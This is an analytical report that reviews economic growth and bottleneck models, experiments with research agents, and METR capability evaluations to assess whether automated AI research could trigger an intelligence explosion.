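### Several loops at once

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI helps to produce more of them. These loops can reinforce one another. Suppose that software and chip design each have λ = 1 and β = 1.5, so that r is 2/3 for each and either would fade on its own. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, so if the two improve together, research labour rises with the square of either one. The growth rate of each is then proportional to S^(2 − 1.5), which rises with S, so the combined loop accelerates.

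Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study networks of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). According to Tadepalli, they treat AI as one sector in an economy-wide loop, in which discoveries in one field help research in others, and examine how the speed of automation affects the outcome. Ord says their model's central assumption is that AI can already do research as well as a person, and that research labour is the number of chips multiplied by S, a measure of how efficiently AI uses computing power.

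This assumption avoids having to define intelligence, but Ord objects that the result is an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, in which the company ends up with an enormous number of AI researchers who are no better than the first one. He suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable once AI can do everything a human researcher does. Lambert claims that AI will not get that far soon, and a model that starts from human-level AI researchers can't test that claim.

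Chip loops are also slow. Ord notes that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Two loops that would produce explosive growth together if both were fast might have little effect on each other for years when one is this slow.

### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to the basic equation for a different reason. It adds all research labour into a single total, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind GPT. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he replaces the single total with a set of research tasks.

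In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still do eventually limit the pace of research, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and has no additional AI labour. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. Each has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion happens.

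Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. An AI that could do 90% of them would raise that limit to roughly 370-fold. The last few human tasks matter so much in this model that how fast AI takes them over can determine whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades.

To estimate the returns to efficiency, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 using logarithmic growth rates. The result depends heavily on which staff figure is used. Davidson and colleagues report that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year, but their calibration implies 110% for software researchers, while research and engineering staff across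 the whole sector have grown by about 23%. With the same growth in efficiency, these figures would give an r of about 1.05, 1.2 and 4.4, respectively.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer, and he estimates from METR's test tasks how research work divides between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the threshold.

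He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the range of published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the available estimates. Of the uncertainty that can be traced to individual inputs, most comes from how fast efficiency grows, for which the published estimates differ more than tenfold.

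The highest estimate would put the returns to efficiency at about 1.4, based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from innovations whose benefits grow as companies train larger models. If only the scale-independent gains continued once computing power stopped growing, the returns to efficiency would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. This is a serious problem for the optimistic estimates, because a software explosion by definition happens without more chips.

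The estimate of capability is even less reliable. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, which ignores the jagged frontier. Choosing which of two experiments to run may take a researcher ten minutes, yet AI might be worse at it than at a programming job that takes a day. METR's tasks are also tidy, averaging 3.2 out of 16 on its messiness scale.

His figure for how work divides between short and long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of over an hour would have lowered the returns to capability from 3.45 to about 1.4. Assuming that research tasks cannot substitute for one another at all would also lower them to about 1.4, and both changes together would lower them to about 0.5. So his finding that efficiency is the likelier constraint is weak evidence against Lambert, whose argument concerns skills that METR's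 tasks barely test.

Another simplification could make the model understate the chance of an explosion. It treats an AI with better research judgment than any person as only a more efficient worker, but such an AI might find research directions that no number of ordinary researchers would. The model also never reaches full automation, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### How long each generation takes

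The basic equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each slightly better AI immediately started work on its successor. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy the next model. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the generation time, and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth reaches a singularity.

If every generation takes at least three months, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to S, so S can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 version, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after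 that six months. Continued forever, the doublings take four years in total. If generation times shrink more slowly, for example to a half, a third and a quarter of the first, their total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

Ord proves that S reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum. The second condition is easy to meet in theory, since adding the same small amount every generation would be enough. He thinks the first is very unlikely to hold. An AI can redesign its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same, and better pretraining takes months.

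The third worked case runs into this limit. Its eleventh doubling would take about five weeks and its seventeenth about nine days. A company that needs two months to train a model could keep to that schedule only if each new model brought several doublings at once.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity. Even in a continuous model, S grows as an exponential of an exponential if its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of S. That requires a rather special equation, but Ord considers such growth the normal form of a super-exponential loop once generations take time. In his sketch of how an explosion might go, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When generations can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off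 as S approaches some ceiling. Fitting the basic equation to the middle of this process would wrongly predict a singularity.

The weakness of this analysis is that ruling out a singularity does little to limit how fast growth can be. If S starts at 2 and each three-month generation squares it, S reaches 65,536 after a year, though it never reaches infinity. In the third worked case, which does have a singularity, S only doubles in the first year. Ord accepts that growth without a singularity could still be dangerous, and notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. But he doesn't estimate how long a generation takes now or how short it could become, which a forecaster would need to know.

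### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration by then, and he argued that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find. He still expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated it.

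Tadepalli's figures support the part of the argument about resources. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year while staff grew 2.4-fold, most of the growth in research effort came from hiring. Without that hiring, AI would have to supply the same increase just to keep progress at its current rate.

The estimate of five to ten times is less secure. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the nine describe the paper's estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. They list several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They are least certain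 about how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The loop's strength depends on this effect, so the economic model can hardly support a confident claim that the loop is several times too weak.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how progress is measured, and a different measure could make it much larger or remove it. In the first worked case, S rises by the same amount every year forever, so the loop already sustains itself if the test is steady absolute gains, but it has only half the strength it needs if the test is a steady percentage gain. Naam's essay uses ECI scores and converts them to METR time horizons. Both measures also rise when companies train models with more computing power, so neither isolates software. No one has established how much more research an AI can do when its ECI score rises by a point.

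A loop that is weak today might also become stronger. Before full automation, doubling S doesn't double research labour, because people still do much of the work. If doubling S raises research labour by only about 7%, then L grows as S^0.1 and the strength of the loop is a tenth of r. With an r of 1.5, that strength is 0.15, nearly seven times too low for the loop to accelerate. After full automation it would accelerate, even if ideas were no easier to find. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but current data can't establish that it wouldn't without an assumption about how the loop changes as AI takes over more tasks. If the jagged frontier keeps people in charge of important parts of the research, the loop may stay close to its present strength.

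The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remained agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions. He also doubted that the answer matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. In November, Smith (2026) went further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and questioned whether AI safety discussions should centre on an explosion.

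### What growth models can and cannot show

Growth models support part of Smith's point, because they show that a large speed-up doesn't require an explosion. Suppose that software has been doubling once a year and that full automation suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. Even with the parameters of the first worked case, where r is 0.5, software doubles about three times in the next year. In the year after that it completes only 0.9 of a doubling, which is slower than before automation. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, reports a similar result from a more detailed model on the Alignment Forum, in which an r of 0.7 still gives 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no increase in computing power. Even if Lambert is right about friction, a year of such rapid progress could still happen.

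The models are much less useful for predicting whether an explosion will happen. Estimates collected by Tadepalli put r at 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the language-model figure, which has a range of 1.07 to 3.21. That figure is the most relevant and points towards acceleration, but all of these estimates come from periods when computing power and research staff were growing together. Such data make it difficult to tell what would have happened with a fixed number of chips, which is one reason to want experiments.

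More data on current progress would be of limited help in predicting whether growth will speed up or fade. An r of 0.83, the chess estimate, leads to a slowdown, while an r of 1.07, Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, leads to an explosion. But if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 13.8 months with the lower r and 11.5 with the higher one, and current measurements of AI software are too noisy to tell these apart reliably. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question unless the form of the equation is already known, because weak growth at one stage can give way to strong growth later. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, for instance, would be faster than exponential but would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued.

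Like the ECI, the basic equation can't show a jagged frontier, because it represents AI software with a single number, S. If AI became twice as efficient at writing code but no better at choosing experiments, S wouldn't indicate which of the two was holding back the research.

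## Bottleneck models: what happens when some research tasks lag

To separate the work that AI speeds up from the work that it doesn't, a model needs at least two parts. The simplest is Amdahl's law, which Lambert applies to the number of agents. It works equally well for a jagged frontier:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a researcher spends four days of a five-day project writing code and running tests, and one day deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and testing ten times faster, the four days shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 1.4 days. Here p is 80% and s is 10, and research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding and testing took no time, the project would still take a day, so research would go only five times faster.

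### How a bottleneck gives way

Once AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, speeding up those tasks further adds little to the overall pace of research, but extending AI to the remaining tasks can add much more.

| Share of work AI accelerates | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling, if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
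| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 |

Automating the first 80% of the work raises the maximum speed-up from 1 to 5, and automating the next 18% raises it from 5 to 50. Each halving of the human share doubles this maximum. A bottleneck can therefore hold research back for years and then ease quickly, and someone who rightly concluded that human judgment was setting the pace might get little warning. But research speeds up sharply only if AI is already far faster than people. If AI is ten times faster, going from 80% to 98% automation raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 8.5.

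Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, three doublings would cut a human share of 20% to 1.3% and raise the ceiling from 5 to 78. This would take about 13 months at the recent pace of 131 days per doubling. But if the last 20% consists mostly of research judgment, and a longer time horizon doesn't bring better judgment, the ceiling stays at 5.

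### Ways round the slow tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, fast work can sometimes replace slow work. For example, a team that would once have debated which of ten training mixes to test might test all ten. Tadepalli's model allows for some of this substitution, which is why it caps the speedup at about 370 times when AI can do 90% of research tasks, whereas Amdahl's law caps it at 10.

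Gustafson's law, from 1988, is based on the observation that people with faster tools often take on bigger problems. The researcher in the example could still spend one day a week on decisions and use the other four to do ten times as much coding and testing. Work that used to take 41 days would then take five, a speed-up of 8.2 times. But if the researcher was already testing the best ideas, the additional tests would be worth less. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, expects such gains on routine problems but not at the frontier of research.

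More tests also produce more results to judge. If each result takes as long to judge as before, ten times as many tests take ten days to judge, and the speed-up falls back to 3.6. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that human researchers won't be able to sort what large numbers of agents produce. AI developers could have the same trouble evaluating changes before using them in the next round of development.

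A bottleneck can also allow progress to accelerate for a while and then stall. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a "growth spurt" and consider it likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. For example, training might consist of two necessary processes, each using half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one but can't improve the other, training still needs about half the original total. Some processes also have a natural limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

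Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. A burst of progress in efficiency would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. However, an AI with uneven capabilities could still meet their condition for a self-sustaining loop, because that condition covers only the capabilities that help improve algorithms. The result might be breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

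### Can thinking replace experiments?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with buses and trains for a commuter. They are complements if each is useful mainly in combination with the other, as with lorries and drivers. The important pair in AI research is cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. Better thinking can reduce the computing power needed, because a careful researcher runs fewer and smaller experiments, but testing an idea eventually requires some.

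AI could increase the supply of research labour very quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They suggest that a company with capable AI researchers could probably start 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work. They add that this argument covers only the thinking part of research, since AI researchers must still run experiments.

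Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use σ% more computing power per worker. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions. The table below uses the standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs, to show research output relative to its starting level when computing power for experiments stays fixed.

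| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

With σ at 0.5, adding a million AI researchers would only double the speed of a company's research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which the feedback loop accelerates. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, as in the basic growth model. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps research effort, so r no longer decides the outcome. The loop could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of people would keep speeding up, which they find fairly implausible.

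### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, and figures for training runs and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They then examined how the companies' computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

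The baseline version uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. The other version uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements. A software-driven explosion is plausible on the first estimate and very unlikely on the second.

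The two versions disagree because the price of computing power fell while the models grew. Companies spent a rising share of their budgets on computing power. Since each unit was getting cheaper relative to wages, the rising share indicates that computing power and labor are substitutes. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by that cost, the same rising share indicates that they are complements.

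Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The baseline relies on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the estimate. The baseline is also unstable, falling to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below the threshold, while the baseline is above it.

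The frontier version has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

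Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors on the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. That seems right about the numbers, but their earlier study made a more lasting contribution by showing that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they could go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

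AI might also ease this bottleneck by getting more information from small experiments. If researchers can predict how an idea will perform from a run a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better at such predictions than people. If it steadily improved, a fixed stock of chips would support a growing number of useful experiments.

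### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The history of language models gives a reason to doubt small experiments. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much more computing power the models then needed. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs.

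Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extended the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs and estimated a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data added a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

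Together, those two changes account for 88% of the gain that could be reconstructed, on a logarithmic scale. The revised paper puts the total at 3,360-fold, about half the figure Tadepalli used for his lowest estimate of efficiency gains.

If this pattern holds, a fixed stock of chips would slow AI research in two ways. Some improvements would bring little benefit without larger training runs, and researchers would struggle to recognise those improvements from small runs. An agent that tested the transformer only on tiny models might have reported a useful gain but missed how much it would matter at larger scale. Some ideas that help at large scale might even look harmful at small scale.

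Scale also affects measurements of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Rapid growth in measured efficiency can therefore come from building bigger models with the same algorithms, and a forecast that credits all of it to research will overestimate what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

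Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model is wrong about this, and illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. No one knows how close real AI research is to this extreme. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the progress since then.

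Better data may explain part of the gain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better-quality data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared old and new training methods and found that data contributed more than changes to the model, though a small test would underestimate any change that helps only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data gives a one-off boost, but that AI might be able to keep producing better material for post-training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

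### Does insight have to come in sequence?

Liang is concerned with how much human thought a task requires, rather than with material limits such as chips and data. He divides a task into many small decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify each novel decision, check the AI's work, correct its mistakes and break the task into pieces. If each of these jobs grows in proportion to the task, so does the total human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as large would still need twice as much effort.

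In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel and people contribute 0.84 units of effort per decision. A far more capable AI that catches most of its own errors reduces this to 0.36. Neither figure falls as the task grows. But the simulations don't test whether real work behaves this way, because Liang assumes that human effort grows in proportion to the task. He acknowledges this and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping".

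Liang also argues that frontier research depends on a chain of insights, each of which needs the one before it. Ten teams can't work on ten successive problems at once if nobody can formulate the second until somebody has solved the first. This is why he thinks AI might compress a century of biology into five to ten years but not five to ten months.

However, an AI can shorten a sequence of research steps by thinking faster at each one. Suppose that a discovery takes 20 steps, each with two weeks of thought and two weeks of experiments. Adding researchers who must wait for one another leaves the total at 80 weeks, while an AI that thinks 100 times as fast needs just over 40. Most forecasting models can't represent this difference, because they treat faster researchers as equivalent to more researchers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the limitations of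 its measure of computing power.

The experiments still take 40 weeks, and thinking faster helps only if the AI can supply the insights. Liang assumes people supply them and leaves fully autonomous AI out of his model, so we can't conclude from it that AI will fail to take over this work. He also names continual learning as the development most likely to prove him wrong, because an AI that learned during a task would face fewer novel decisions as it went.

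### More agents, similar ideas

Some research supports the concern that parallel agents tend to try the same things. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites the study "Artificial Hivemind", which found that language models' ideas cluster in narrow parts of the range of possible ideas. The survey suggests this may be a structural property of current models, in which case adding agents wouldn't fix it.

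Agents also duplicate one another's work even when they can see what the others have done. In a programming test described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), four agents shared their attempts and notes while converting a software library into low-level machine instructions. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. The first overlap happened before either agent could see the other's attempt. Before the second, one agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other would have had to reread that note at the right time to avoid repeating the work.

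*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou et al., 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents on four tasks, running each arrangement three times. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the four together had the same budget as the single agent. On average, the four agents scored 21% higher on a programming contest problem and 10% higher on an optimisation problem, and made a piece of chip software 14% faster by cycle count. On the remaining task, improving a script that trains a small language model, they did no better than the single agent. That task is the closest of the four to AI research, although each training run lasted only five minutes.

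Both arrangements tended to stall. On the contest problem, the second half of the budget improved the four agents' average score by only 1.2%. Tan and colleagues found that agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as their record of past attempts grew. The researchers therefore tried a team of four agents that could see one another's solutions but periodically discarded everything except the best solution. This team did best on all four tasks, including the language-model script, where it reduced prediction error by 2%.

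In a separate test, agents that had already stalled on the contest problem either continued or started afresh from their best solution. Continuing improved the team's score by 1.4%, while starting afresh improved it by 9.2% at about 60% of the cost. So part of the apparent law of diminishing returns comes from how people organise agents, which they can fix. Restarting has diminishing returns too, though. The first restart in the main experiment raised the contest score by 11.2% and the third by 1.7%, perhaps because the solutions were approaching the best possible. Since the budget was the same throughout, the experiment doesn't establish what a company would gain by paying for four times as many agents.

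Communication between agents can help or hurt their results. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents write faster software for graphics chips. Software from agents that shared findings and had specialised roles ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than software from independent agents, and in 1.3–33.9% less time than software from agents that only shared findings. The two ranges imply that on at least one task, sharing without roles produced software roughly 10% slower than no sharing did. Zhou and colleagues warn that indiscriminate sharing can make a team settle on one approach too early.

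Agents don't always make full use of the computing power they have, either. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that graphics chips frequently sat idle while agents tried to improve scientific models, partly because the agents ran experiments one after another when they could have run them in parallel. Better planning would have let the agents in those runs do more experiments on the same chips. Their ideas also narrowed over time to adjusting settings and combining existing models.

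The clearest gains from adding more agents come from robotics. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes agents that search for better ways to control a robot, try them on real machines and copy successful methods from one another. Adding agents drastically reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. But each new agent came with its own robot, so the capacity for experiments grew as fast as the number of agents. An AI company whose agents share a fixed stock of chips can't expand its capacity this way, because each additional agent leaves less computing power for the others' experiments.

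## Controlled tests of AI on research tasks

How much a bottleneck matters depends on which research tasks AI still does badly. Researchers can test this by giving agents, or people working with agents, the same job under known conditions and comparing the results. METR has run many such experiments. In its latest round, AI completed well-specified tasks that take a person about a working week. AI also designed evaluations for METR's staff, but the staff found none of them useful.

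### METR's November update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They needed longer tasks than METR already had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, were eight hours or longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended work.

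AI is still improving exponentially on the well-specified tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year, compared with about sevenfold at the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used.

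This is faster than at least one specialist expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November the longest time horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours, which is near the top of the range Cotra had thought likely. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then.

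METR's evaluations of individual models show a similar pattern. In September it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, partly on a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. Anthropic could suggest edits to the summary before METR approved the final text.

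### Two tests of judgment

The November update also includes tasks with no automatic check. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. The task comes close to real research judgment because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and whether the result would be meaningful. METR employees considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

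Accounts of the evaluation-design result differ. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. They may both be right, since a design could meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use. If so, the models have improved a good deal in a year but still haven't produced anything of practical value to METR.

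Interpreting this result also requires knowing how often METR's staff would find a human proposal useful, since most research ideas are not worth pursuing, whoever has them. Suppose the staff would want to use one in 20 proposals from competent researchers. If AI proposals were equally good, a batch of 20 would still contain no useful ones about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Having the staff judge a mix of human and AI proposals, without knowing which were which, would show how much of the failure was due to AI. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison, but scoring philosophical arguments is quite different from choosing between two ways of training a model.

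METR had tried other open-ended tasks before November. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. METR used these tasks as secondary evidence and based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had access to the model for ten business days.

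Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others have studied agents doing open-ended research in a project called CRUX.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

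METR needs a mix of successes and failures to estimate a model's time horizon. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to more than a working week.

The human times are uncertain too. People have often not been timed on the longest tasks, so METR has to estimate how long they would take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much this matters. METR's original analysis averages only the times of people who completed a task and treats that average as exact. When nobody succeeded, it uses a rougher estimate.

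Accounting for the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human testers were, as a group, faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92 hours.

Errors like these affect the trend much less. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time doesn't change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical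 expert, and AI would be improving faster than the chart indicates.

Better human data would be expensive. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take METR seven and a half years of skilled labour, and the tasks might become too easy for AI before the work was finished. For tests of judgment, experts must also grade every answer, and they may disagree. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

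AI companies have better evidence about research because they can watch their own staff do it, but they have commercial reasons to keep that evidence private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Agents that train other models

In some tests, an agent carries out a piece of AI development from beginning to end. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the agent receives one of four small language models that have only been pretrained, and has to improve the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, medical questions, general conversation and the use of software tools. It has ten hours on a single high-end chip and no human help. The agent may write any code, find its own training data and choose its own method, but it may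 not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or substitute a different model.

The final score is an average across all the models and benchmarks. In the results published in March, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same small models scored 51.1%. Those developers had far more than ten hours and one chip, so the gap isn't a fair measure of skill. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since Opus 4.6.

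The agents' gains look smaller when compared with prompting alone. The blog post *To Train or To Game* points out that the untrained models scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. The best agent's training raised the score about five percentage points above that, or 15% of the gap between the prompted models and the developers' own versions.

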